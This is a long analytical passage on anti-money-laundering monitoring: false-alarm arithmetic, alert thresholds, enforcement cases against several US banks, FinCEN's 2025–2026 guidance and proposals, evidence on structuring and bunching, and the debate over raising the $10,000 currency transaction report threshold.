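| Launderers | 100 | 90 |
| Honest customers | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are correct, or 1.8%. Analysts have to review about 56 customers for each launderer they find. In general, if p is the share of customers who launder money, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

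share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even if the software caught every launderer, the share of alerts that are correct would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 8.3%. A second check on the flagged customers would help even more. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 81 launderers and about 250 honest customers, so nearly a quarter of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the bank would miss 19 launderers instead of ten.

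An often-repeated figure is that 95% of automatic alerts at real banks are false positives. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites it as an average from earlier statistics. If it is right, about one alert in 20 leads to a report. That share is a weak measure of accuracy, because analysts may close alerts on real launderers, and a bank that files reports to avoid blame raises the share without finding more crime.

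"False-positive rate" also has two meanings. It can be the share of honest customers who set off an alert, which is 5% in the example, or the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 98%. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) reports false positives below 3% for a machine-learning system and above 95% for rule-based systems. Unless both figures are shares of the same thing, the comparison doesn't show that the machine-learning system is better.

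### What a machine-learning model found

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives clearer numbers, from a test on SAML-D, an artificial set of transactions. The test reflected the limits that investigators face, including rare crimes and few staff. The best single model, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, raised 72 alerts in the test period, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. Adding a model that combined several scores reduced the alerts to 65, of which 59 were correct. Investigators would therefore have seven fewer alerts to review but would miss five more laundering transactions.

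As in Project Hertha, high precision can come with many missed cases. The study also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.0469. This measure averages a model's precision as it lowers its threshold to find more of the laundering, and a perfect model scores 1. Because 64 of the first 72 alerts were correct, the area must be at least 0.73 times the share of all laundering that those 64 represent. If both figures come from the same test, those 72 alerts caught at most about 6% of the laundering. The researchers warn that the numbers do not transfer to real mobile-money platforms.

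DNB, a Norwegian bank, tested a model with less extreme results. It cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review that cites a 2020 study. A bank would have to decide whether halving the reviews is worth missing a fifth of the suspicious cases.

### Tuning the rules

Every threshold involves this trade-off, and a bank can estimate how many reportable cases it misses. Suppose it investigates customers who score above 3, and another 10,000 customers score between 2 and 3. It reviews a random 200 of those 10,000 as if they had set off alerts. If four reviews lead to a SAR, the bank is probably missing about 200 reportable cases in that range. Because four is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 500, and a larger sample would narrow that estimate. The bank can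 then compare the missed cases with the cost of 10,000 more reviews.

FFIEC expects banks to test their thresholds periodically, have someone independent check that the system works, and look for gaps in a rule before they switch it on. A rule meant to catch structuring, for instance, is of little use if it triggers only above $10,000 in a day. Better filters would flag, for example, cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or $3,000 transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.

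Bank of America ran such tests but did not act on them. On 13 October 2026, three federal agencies announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against it. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law-firm commentary, reports that the bank's tests had repeatedly found reportable activity below its thresholds. In 2021 the bank nevertheless adjusted its system in a way that lowered customers' risk weights overall. It described the aim as "case load reduction" and the missed SARs as "permissible". When it later lowered the thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff.

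The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found that the bank had filed no SAR for 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), the bank had too few investigators, and its software sometimes failed to open a case. Hiring more investigators doesn't help when the software opens no case for them to review, and lowering the threshold only lengthens the queue if nobody can review the extra cases.

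Staffing has to influence an alert threshold to some extent, because an alert is useless if nobody reads it. But a bank should first decide how many suspicious cases it can justify missing, and then hire enough people to meet that target. If it instead sets the threshold to fit its current staff, it can always eliminate a backlog by raising the threshold, even if that means missing more suspicious cases.

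### How baselines go wrong

A new customer has no history, so the bank can only estimate his activity from his stated plans and his peer group. But a launderer who wants to deposit $8,000 a day can say he is opening a bakery. Until the account has a reliable record, a low temporary limit protects the bank better than a limit based on a guess about expected activity. It also gets in the way of honest new businesses, which often have large and irregular payments in their first weeks. A newly started AI agent would also have no history.

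Gradual increases are harder to detect because the customer's average rises with them. Suppose the consultant increases his daily deposit by 10% each month, and the bank updates his average monthly but keeps the standard deviation at $200. After two years he deposits about $2,955 a day. The last monthly increase is the largest, but it is only $269, so the deposit scores 1.3 against the previous month's average. Against his original baseline, it scores about 13.

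It can prevent this by keeping the original baseline alongside the updated one and asking for an explanation when the two diverge. An owner who has opened a second shop, for example, can show the lease. If the baseline simply updates automatically, no one asks for that explanation. FFIEC says that changes to a bank's monitoring systems should generally require approval from the compliance officer or senior management, and that the bank should define who may alter a customer's expected activity.

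A bank that uses peer groups can also treat customers unequally. Someone who drives a taxi, does building work and sends money to relatives abroad may have no close peers, and the bank may compare him with salaried employees. If honest people in his position set off alerts twice as often as the employees, they face twice as many reviews, even if both groups commit crimes at the same rate. More reviews tend to produce more SARs. A model trained on those SARs may then rate the group as riskier, partly because the bank reviewed it more often.

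American banks have to manage this risk while the government encourages them to pay attention to particular groups. FinCEN and other regulators issued an advisory in June 2026 about people without permission to work, and the November proposal on beneficial owners would affirm that banks may ask about immigration status. WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine how banks justified collecting this information. Because immigration status alone does not show whether a deposit is suspicious, a bank that asks about it should be able to connect the question to evidence about the customer's transactions.

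Even a correct alert can be hard to explain. An analyst can write that $2,000 was far above the consultant's usual $300, but a score from LightGBM or a graph neural network comes with no such simple reason. The analyst has to work out which facts mattered before writing the narrative. FFIEC requires management to be able to explain its filtering criteria. Customers usually get no explanation, because banks keep their monitoring rules secret.

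### The case for a uniform limit

A uniform limit avoids most of these failures. It works from a customer's first day, does not rise when a customer gradually spends more, and treats people who deposit the same amount the same way. A supervisor can check it without access to each customer's history. It also caps the daily loss from a hijacked account at the same amount for everyone, whereas a personal limit may be highest for wealthy customers, who are the most attractive targets for thieves.

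However, in the example, any single limit high enough for the bakery to trade would leave the consultant almost unprotected. Exempting the bakery from a lower limit would let it trade, but deciding which customers deserve exemptions requires much of the same information as setting a baseline.

Personal baselines work best alongside a ceiling that no customer can raise merely by using the account more. The bank might set one ceiling for individuals and a higher one for shops that have shown evidence of their takings. It can then use the baselines to choose whom to review, so a wrong baseline mainly wastes an analyst's time. If it uses them to block payments, it needs stronger evidence or a quick way for an honest customer to get the payment through.

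### FinCEN's April 2026 proposal

FinCEN wants banks to spend more effort on higher-risk customers and less on others. The false-alarm arithmetic supports this. With the same software as before, only 0.2% of alerts would be correct in a group where one customer in 10,000 launders money, compared with 27% in a group where one in 50 does. But the benefit depends on the bank judging customers' risk correctly, and launderers have a reason to look low-risk. FinCEN also warns banks not to automatically dismiss possible structuring as unimportant, because it may be connected to drug trafficking or other serious crime.

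The proposal would explicitly require banks to assess their risks and base their controls on the results. It distinguishes establishing a programme, which means designing its policies, testing, training and leadership, from implementing it. A bank with a properly established programme would face FinCEN enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. The bank could lose this protection if its risks changed significantly and it did not update the programme's design. The proposal would not change criminal liability.

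FinCEN accepts that a bank cannot find and report every illicit transaction that passes through it. A programme can be effective even if criminals sometimes misuse the bank in minor ways. The FFIEC manual already says that complete detection is impossible, so the main change would be in how regulators respond to failures.

FinCEN's examples of serious failure include monitoring systems that leave out material volumes or types of transactions, and banks consistently ignoring warnings. Bank of America's conduct would probably still qualify. A single badly tuned rule, such as the one TD Bank applied to Zelle payments, might not qualify if the rest of the system worked. FinCEN doesn't specify what miss rate would be too high, so cases between these two are open to argument.

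The proposal would also stop examiners from substituting their own judgement for a bank's reasonable decisions about risk. FinCEN argues that banks know their customers better than regulators do. But banks also pay for the analysts, so they have an incentive to limit compliance spending, and Bank of America probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Examiners could still check whether a bank's decisions follow from its risk assessment, and independent testers would still have to look for weaknesses. Those checks will matter more if regulators act less often on individual mistakes.

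The public comment period closed on 9 June 2026. As of August, FinCEN had set no date for a final rule, according to the accounting and advisory firm BDO (2026). On 10 September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still described the rule as awaiting a final version. Banks would have about 12 months to comply after the rule became final. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

Three other bank regulators jointly proposed matching rules, but the Federal Reserve issued its own version in July. That version left out a requirement to notify and consult FinCEN 30 days before significant supervisory action. If both versions became final unchanged, FinCEN's rule would require the Federal Reserve to do this when it used powers delegated by FinCEN, but not when it used its own banking powers.

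## Published and secret thresholds

The $10,000 reporting threshold is public, but banks do not tell customers which payments lead staff to review an account. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) reports that banks generally set confidential thresholds below $10,000 because they expect launderers to stay under the public one. These thresholds also differ between banks, since FinCEN expects each bank to fit its monitoring to its own products, locations and customers (*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

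The legal threshold has to be public because businesses such as banks, car dealers and jewellers need to know when to file. Their customers don't strictly need to know it, and in 1989 the Treasury planned to keep its local targeting orders confidential. But prosecutors in a structuring case must prove that the customer knew about the reporting duty, which would be very hard if the threshold were secret.

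An alert threshold only determines which payments an analyst looks at. It requires nothing of customers, so they don't need to be told what it is. Publishing it would show launderers how much they could move without attracting attention. Jensen and colleagues describe confidentiality as the main defence that simple threshold systems have against splitting.

Limits that stop a payment fall between these two cases, since customers need to know how much they can withdraw from a cash machine. US rules on electronic transfers generally require banks to disclose such limits in detail. Under official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a bank can withhold the details if keeping them confidential is essential to security, but it must still disclose that limits exist. From the model wording on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, customers learn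 only that "for security reasons, there are limits" on the number of transfers they can make.

### What banks may tell customers

SAR confidentiality protects the report on a particular customer. A bank's general alert threshold doesn't reveal whether the bank has reported anyone, so SAR confidentiality alone doesn't require the bank to keep the threshold secret. But bank employees have often treated the whole subject as forbidden. National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* (2026) explains that an employee who even accidentally implies that a SAR exists may lose their job, and the bank may face civil penalties.

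In June 2025, regulators asked the public how to reduce payment fraud, and some respondents asked how much a bank could tell a customer it might have reported. FinCEN and the banking supervisors answered in the joint statement of September 2026 that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with the customer or with another bank. It may say that it rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud, or that it is closing the account because of suspicious activity. It may also warn a customer that he could be unknowingly taking part in a money mule scheme.

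Maya's bank could therefore explain how mule schemes work and tell her why it was closing her account, but it could not tell her that it had filed a SAR.

The statement permits these explanations but does not require them. National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* points out that a bank does not have to keep an account open just because the customer asks for a reason. An employee still takes less risk by saying nothing than by explaining in the wrong words.

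### Payments just below a public threshold

If people avoid a known threshold, unusually many payments should fall just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. Nershi (2020), in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice*, looked for bunching on cryptocurrency exchanges, which under FATF's 2019 standard must check a customer's identity for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more.

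Nershi collected public records of trades between ordinary money and bitcoin or ether. The final sample covers 23 exchanges in eight countries, and the main results cover 34 days in July and August 2020. Nershi counted the trades in bands of 10 dollars or euros and fitted a smooth curve to the counts within 250 dollars or euros of the threshold, leaving out the 100-dollar or 100-euro range just below it. Nershi then used the curve to estimate how many trades would have fallen in that range without the identity check, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

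| Currency traded for | Excess for bitcoin | Excess for ether |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dollars | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Euros | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Yen | 18.1 | 17.9 |

All six estimates are statistically significant. Nershi reads them as multiples of the number of trades the curve predicted, which would mean nearly six times as many bitcoin trades for dollars just below the threshold as predicted. For Singapore, Nershi takes an estimate of 1.3 to mean 134% of the predicted number. These multiples are doubtful because the statistical tests use zero, not one, as the value for no excess. The study is better evidence that bunching exists than of how large it is.

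Nershi found no significant excess on American exchanges. But the American estimate for bitcoin is too imprecise to rule out an excess as large as the British one, so the finding doesn't show that American exchanges enforced the rules better.

People also like round numbers, which could produce bunching near 1,000 without any identity check. Nershi found no significant excess below 700 or 1,300 when the exchanges were grouped by currency, but those numbers are less round than 1,000. The British exchange Extstock provides a better test, because it applied the €1,000 threshold whatever currency the customer used. Trades of ether for dollars bunched around $1,115, just below the dollar value of €1,000, while trades of ether for bitcoin, which needed no identity check, did not bunch below €1,000. A preference for round numbers alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

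Bunching does not show why people chose those amounts. The trade records give times, quantities and prices but no names, so a $950 trade could be one part of a $9,500 sale or all that someone wanted to sell. Nershi accepts that some people may have avoided the check for privacy, but argues that most would not bother unless they had something to hide, because the check is quick and covers all their later trades. This argument is a guess about motive. Some of the business owners IRS agents interviewed had ordinary reasons for keeping their transactions small, such as an insurance limit on cash.

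Honest people can also lose their accounts when banks treat closeness to a threshold as proof of evasion. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) says many banks felt pressure from supervisors to report any cash transactions approaching $10,000. Several SARs on one customer often created an expectation that the bank would end the relationship. Some restaurants, convenience stores and hair stylists may have lost their accounts this way, although the law firm gives no figures.

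### Looking for a leaked threshold

Bunching below a secret threshold would suggest that someone had leaked it. Jensen and colleagues tested for this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where one of them worked. They examined two types of payment from 2019, about 50,000 transactions of one and 250,000 of the other, and looked for an excess just below the bank's thresholds and a shortage above them. They found no evidence of splitting in either type of payment.

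The study also compared payments before and after a change in the bank's rules. Spar Nord dropped one of the thresholds in 2020 or 2021, which would have removed any reason to stay below it. The amounts paid in the month before the change did not differ significantly from those in the same period a year later.

The researchers tested how much splitting their method could miss by adding split payments to simulated data. When they split 0.5% of the transactions, they detected the splitting in every version of the test. When they split 0.1%, they missed it in the smaller dataset, where they had replaced 49 large payments with 106 smaller ones. A single gang with a leaked threshold might make no more payments than that. Spar Nord has other rules that can flag payments below the thresholds, so a launderer would gain less from knowing them.

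The contrast between the two studies fits the idea that secrecy prevents bunching. But a Danish bank and a group of crypto exchanges differ in many other ways, including their customers and how easily people can split a payment.

### What random review adds

Suppose Victor has $126,000 in cash, and the only check is a report on any day when his cash deposits total more than $10,000. He can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of 14 days.

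Now suppose the bank also reviews each deposit with a probability of 5%, regardless of its size. If p is the chance of review and n the number of deposits, the chance that the bank reviews at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 14 deposits, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

| Deposits, one a day | Amount of each | Reported to FinCEN | Chance of at least one random review |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | $126,000 | Yes | 5% |
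| 14 | $9,000 | No | 51% |
| 28 | $4,500 | No | 76% |
| 126 | $1,000 | No | 99.8% |

Each control makes up for a weakness in the other. With random review alone, Victor would do best to deposit everything at once and accept a 5% chance of review. The reporting threshold discourages that, and random review makes splitting riskier with each additional deposit.

The calculation assumes that the bank chooses each deposit for review independently. If the bank picks 5% of its customers and reviews everything they do, Victor's risk stays at 5% no matter how many deposits he makes. It would rise only if he used several people, each of whom the bank could pick separately.

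It also counts a review as a success even if the analyst notices nothing. A single $9,000 deposit can look ordinary. If an analyst recognises the splitting in only one review out of five, the bank's chance of catching Victor falls from 51% to about 13%. Smaller deposits may be even harder to recognise, and if halving a deposit also halves the chance that an analyst recognises it, further splitting barely changes his total risk.

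The bank must also look beyond the deposit it selected. On average, random review covers 5% of Victor's money no matter how he divides it. If the analyst checks one $9,000 deposit and closes the case, the other $117,000 gets through. If she opens his account history, she can add up all 14 deposits, but only if he made them at the same bank. To stop him rather than report him, she also has to do this before he moves the money.

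Honest customers make many payments too. A shop that deposits its takings on 250 days a year would face 12 or 13 reviews, and a bank with a million cash deposits would have to conduct 50,000. Reviewing only 0.5% of deposits would reduce that to 5,000, but the chance of reviewing at least one of Victor's 14 deposits would fall to about 7%.

*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) says banks are already adept at detecting deposits structured to stay below the public threshold. It adds that criminals try to avoid the tedium of splitting deposits by mixing their cash with the takings of restaurants and other businesses. Random review does not make mixing riskier in the same way, because the launderer can add criminal cash to deposits the business would have made anyway.

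### How secret rules leak

A person can find a secret limit by testing it if they can see which payments are refused. When a payment company refuses everything above a fixed amount, each attempt shows whether the limit is higher or lower than the amount tried. About a dozen attempts could locate a limit below $10,000 to within a few dollars, and an AI agent could make them in seconds. The company can restrict the number of attempts or start a review after a series of refusals.

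A confidential alert is harder to test because the payment goes through as usual. But if the bank later asks where the money came from, the customer can guess that something about the payment attracted attention. Asking randomly chosen customers the same question would make that guess less reliable.

Bank employees may know a secret threshold without having to test for it. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases in which insiders helped criminals launder money, and TD Bank employees took bribes to open accounts. Regularly changing a threshold makes a leak less useful, and a bank can use the bunching test to look for leaks. Neither helps much if the corrupt employee can still see the new threshold.

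Secrecy can also hide a bad rule from people who would object to it. FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could raise. According to the Justice Department, the bank acknowledged in documents from as early as 2005 that staffing determined the limits. In 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

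U.S. Bank tested a sample of transactions below its alert thresholds. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that 25% to 80% of the tested transactions involved suspicious activity. The bank then stopped the testing and kept its alert caps. FinCEN says the caps caused the bank to miss thousands of suspicious transactions, and that management ignored warnings from its own staff. The bank paid $613 million in total for failures in its anti-money-laundering programme. Customers could not have discovered the caps, so only employees and supervisors could have objected.

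A customer whose bank closes his account and mentions only "suspicious activity" has a similar problem. A restaurant owner, for example, can't know that he should produce his insurance policy or explain last month's wedding bookings, and he can't tell whether the bank applied the same threshold to a competitor.

### Combining public rules with undisclosed checks

Random review avoids some of these problems because it works even if everyone knows the rate. Victor may know that the bank reviews 5% of deposits, but he can't tell which ones it will choose. If the bank draws the sample after the deposits arrive, a corrupt employee can't reveal the selection in advance either. The bank could therefore publish the rule and let outsiders argue about whether 5% is too high.

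But analysts who review customers at random spend most of their time on honest ones. Confidential alerts direct analysts to unusual-looking activity, including departures from a customer's baseline, so they do less work for each launderer they find. A bank can use those alerts for most of its reviews and choose the rest at random. The random reviews show what the alerts miss, as long as the bank doesn't stop them when the results are embarrassing, as U.S. Bank did.

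The bank can keep the alert threshold secret and still give the customer a chance to respond. It can identify the deposits that concern it, ask for an explanation and let someone who did not make the original decision read the reply. The restaurant owner can explain those deposits without knowing that the software flags totals above $7,000.

Supervisors need the actual thresholds and the results of tests below them, since customers cannot check either. Records of closed cases would also help, but FinCEN said in its October 2025 answers that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. If a bank keeps no such record, an examiner can see that an analyst closed an alert but may not know why.

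## How useful threshold reports are

Anyone who knows the public $10,000 threshold can try to stay below it, so most of the people reported for exceeding it are probably honest. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, financial institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs, or about 59,000 a day, and 4.8 million SARs, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, used FinCEN's estimate of the total annual cost to calculate a cost of about $3.40 per report. At the 2025 volume, that would be about $73 million a year. In GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), some bankers called estimates like this reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81 per report. At $81, the yearly total would be $1.7 billion.

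### How many reports investigators open

Institutions filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had accessed about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's online portal. Reports from 2014 had been available the longest, but agencies had accessed only 7.6% of them.

The portal records an access when someone opens or downloads a report. This count misses some use, because an investigator can read parts of a CTR on the search results screen without opening it, or pass a downloaded copy to colleagues. The count also includes reports that nobody reads, since a user can download up to 5,000 at once.

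The biggest omission is the searches that several federal agencies run on copies of FinCEN's data in their own systems. GAO added the available records from those systems and found that agencies had accessed about 4 million of the 167 million reports in fiscal 2023, or less than 3%. This is lower than 5.4% because it covers only one year of use. The share accessed over the whole decade, in FinCEN's system or the agencies' own, must be at least 5.4%, but GAO could not calculate it.

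A high access rate doesn't prove that a report is useful either. Agencies accessed 52% of the CTRs that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of those that named one to five. A report with more names matches more searches, and some investigators said these long reports were hard to interpret and produced false matches.

### What investigators get from them

Investigators mostly use CTRs as a database. They search a suspect's name to see which banks he has used and who has handled cash for him. In fiscal 2025, agencies ran about 64 million searches of FinCEN's data, which also includes SARs and other reports. A database can be useful even if most entries never match a search, but that would be a reason to collect almost anything, so the case for CTRs also needs evidence that the matches help solve crimes.

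Criminal investigations rarely begin with a CTR. In fiscal 2025, the IRS's criminal investigators began 11.7% of their investigations because of a report to FinCEN. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so CTRs started about 1% of all IRS criminal investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), which campaigns against these reports, gives 9.2% as the share of all investigations that began with a CTR, overstating the true share more than eightfold.

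CTRs turn up much more often once an investigation is under way. In 66.8% of the investigations the IRS opened that year, the main subject was associated with at least one CTR. However, a restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud would have CTRs on file whether or not anyone had used them. FinCEN also reports a 98% conviction rate for IRS cases in which the main subject had a report on file, but gives no rate for cases without one.

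GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to CTRs, and 60% replied. From the replies, it estimated that 91% of agencies considered CTRs important to their work. But 90% could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Similarly, 91% could have used bank records, though an investigator has to know which bank to ask. Agencies valued CTRs most for their account information, which can identify the bank.

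FinCEN's own survey is more favourable. About 91% of the users who replied in fiscal 2025 found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN tracks this result as a performance measure, but warns that a low response rate may make the survey less useful. GAO found that only 2% to 10% of users replied to FinCEN's surveys between 2018 and 2022. People who rarely use the data may be less likely to answer.

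None of these figures measures what happens when criminals try to avoid a CTR. Many investigators told GAO that the threshold pushes launderers into splitting their cash deposits, which banks then report as suspicious. SARs listed more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Without the CTR, some launderers would deposit their cash in one go and attract less attention. But the SAR counts also include honest customers' deposits that happened to fall just below $10,000.

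### Why higher fines can make reports less informative

A bank that fails to report a launderer may have to pay a large fine, as TD Bank did. If it reports an honest customer, it pays only the cost of the report. Banks therefore have a reason to file SARs defensively, on customers they do not really suspect. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, analyses the consequences with a model of one payment, one bank and one government authority:

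1. The payment is either legitimate or laundering, and neither the bank nor the authority knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low warning signal, which is usually right but sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to report the payment.
4. The authority sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how much effort to put into investigating.
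5. If the authority proves laundering in a payment that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. It will be high for 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080 payments, the authority knows where to concentrate its effort. It investigates 803 of them and 89 of the unreported payments, and finds 67 cases of laundering. If the bank reports everything, the authority has to choose at random:

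| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports every payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Payments investigated | 892 | 892 |
| Laundering cases found | 67 | 9 |

The authority does the same number of investigations but finds far less, because a report no longer distinguishes one payment from another.

The bank will report a payment even when the signal is low if

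q × I × F > c

where q is the chance that the payment is laundering, I is the chance that the authority investigates it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting. In the example, q is 1 in 892, because 10 of the 8,920 payments with a low signal are laundering, and I is about 1%. If a report costs $50, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million (892 × 100 × $50).

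A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 per payment and the fine is below about $71,000, the bank would spend less by not monitoring at all and paying the occasional fine. Reports are most informative when the fine is between these two levels.

Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report to discourage needless ones. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting in the example and raise the upper limit to about $8.9 million. The model also implies that if the authority investigates more unreported payments, it should reduce the fine, because the bank responds to the two combined. Legislators, however, tend to increase both investigations and fines when they become more worried about a crime.

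Takáts argues that American experience fits the model, because fines and the number of SARs rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. But many other things changed over the same years, including investigators' priorities after the September 2001 attacks, so the pattern is weak evidence that higher fines caused the fall in prosecutions.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, from Italy, to compare changes in reporting before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks therefore need not lead to "crying wolf". This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes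 the upper limit.

American banks have reported both too much and too little. Some reported deposits only because they were near $10,000, while U.S. Bank capped its alerts based on how many staff it had. Lower fines might reduce needless reports, but they would also make it cheaper to neglect monitoring. A fee on reports would avoid this problem only if the bank had already paid for good monitoring, because otherwise the fee would give it another reason not to monitor.

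### What the October 2025 guidance changed

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the banking supervisors issued guidance meant to reduce defensive filing without changing the fines. It answers four questions, and each answer is that banks have to do less than many of them believed.

The first answer is that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, although banks must still look for structuring.

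The second answer concerns customers whom a bank has already reported. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. People came to treat this as a duty to review each reported customer separately. The guidance says banks have no such duty and may rely on their ordinary monitoring if it can catch further suspicious activity.

The third answer gives the timetable for banks that still want to follow the old suggestion. If a bank detects suspicious activity on day 0 and files a SAR on day 30, it can watch the account until day 120 and file the next SAR by day 150. A bank that doesn't follow the suggestion applies the normal deadlines to any new suspicious activity.

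Finally, a bank does not have to document a decision not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough. This may reduce defensive filing more than the first answer does, because filing can be easier when a bank expects to have to justify every decision not to file. But without a record, a bank may find it harder to defend itself if the customer later turns out to be a money launderer.

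The guidance does not change the law, so missing a launderer can still cost a bank much more than filing a needless report. In Takáts's terms, the guidance slightly lowers the cost of not reporting but leaves the fine unchanged. FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, which ended just before the guidance came out, so that figure cannot show whether banks have responded to it.

### Reports that a computer reads

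In Takáts's model, needless reports do harm because the authority cannot tell one report from another. A computer can compare many reports at once, which weakens that assumption. In late December 2025, FinCEN announced that it had analysed more than 1 million CTRs and about 87,000 SARs in an operation against money services businesses near the Mexican border. Holland & Knight's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (2026) reports that FinCEN targeted more than 100 businesses, sent notices of investigation to six, referred dozens to the IRS for examination and wrote to more than 50 others about their compliance.

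This kind of analysis can use reports that no investigator would open. Suppose one currency exchange office reports ten times as much cash as others of its size in the same town. It stands out only because FinCEN also has the ordinary reports from its competitors. GAO's access figures cover law enforcement agencies, so they presumably do not include such analysis by FinCEN.

The operation shows that FinCEN can use a large number of reports to choose whom to investigate, but not how often it chooses correctly. A notice of investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and most of the businesses received only a letter, though FinCEN said penalties and criminal referrals might follow. FinCEN did not say how much the CTRs contributed beyond the SARs. It could test this by repeating the analysis without CTRs below $20,000 and checking which businesses it would have missed.

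Bulk analysis also searches the records of people nobody suspects, and SARs that banks file to protect themselves can still distort the results. FinCEN's leads can be biased or false, just as banks' own alerts can.

### The case for a higher threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO, a threshold with the same purchasing power would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Annual CTR filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, and inflation probably explains part of the increase. Bankers told GAO that better software also helps them find more transactions to add together.

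Many cash transactions are only slightly above the threshold, so raising it modestly would greatly reduce the number of CTRs. Raising it to $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of those filed in fiscal 2023, and adjusting it fully for inflation would have eliminated at least 90%.

The STREAMLINE Act, which Republican senators introduced on 21 October 2025, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000. According to Mondaq, it would also raise the two main SAR thresholds, from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, and require regular adjustments for inflation. The main bank and credit union associations support the bill, arguing that banks could spend more time on real suspicions and would have less reason to drop honest customers whose cash transactions keep triggering reports.

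Privacy is another argument for raising the threshold, because fewer customers would have to give their details for a CTR. Some customers dislike doing this so much that they cancel or split a large transaction when they learn about the report. The bank may then have to file a SAR on someone who only wanted privacy.

### The case against

An estimated 76% of the agencies in GAO's survey thought that a higher threshold would hurt their work. Homeland Security investigators said the change could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold. A launderer could also make larger deposits without triggering a CTR. With a $30,000 threshold, moving $1 million this way would take about 34 deposits instead of 100.

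The IRS's criminal investigators object most strongly. In nearly half of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a CTR below $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. The IRS reports that the median amounts on the CTRs its investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543.

These figures are less persuasive than they look. About 65% of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less, so a random selection of them would also have a median below $20,000. Some of the subjects must also have had larger CTRs or SARs, which would still have led investigators to their accounts. The IRS would need to show how many cases it would have missed or lost without the smaller reports.

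Still, GAO's data gives the IRS some support. Agencies open large CTRs only slightly more often than small ones, and other features of a report matter more:

| CTRs | Filed in fiscal years | Accessed in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---:|
| $50,000 or less | 2014–2023 | 2.2% |
| Above $50,000 | 2014–2023 | 3.4% |
| From banks and other depository institutions | 2019–2023 | 2.7% |
| From casinos | 2019–2023 | 4.3% |
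| From money services businesses | 2019–2023 | 9.8% |
| Naming a restaurant or bar | 2014–2023 | 1.6% |
| Naming a petrol station | 2014–2023 | 1.5% |

Most of the CTRs that agencies accessed were for $20,000 or less, because there are so many reports of that size. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would therefore remove more than half of the reports that agencies access, along with a larger number that they don't. It would save banks a lot of work, but it is a crude way to get rid of unused reports.

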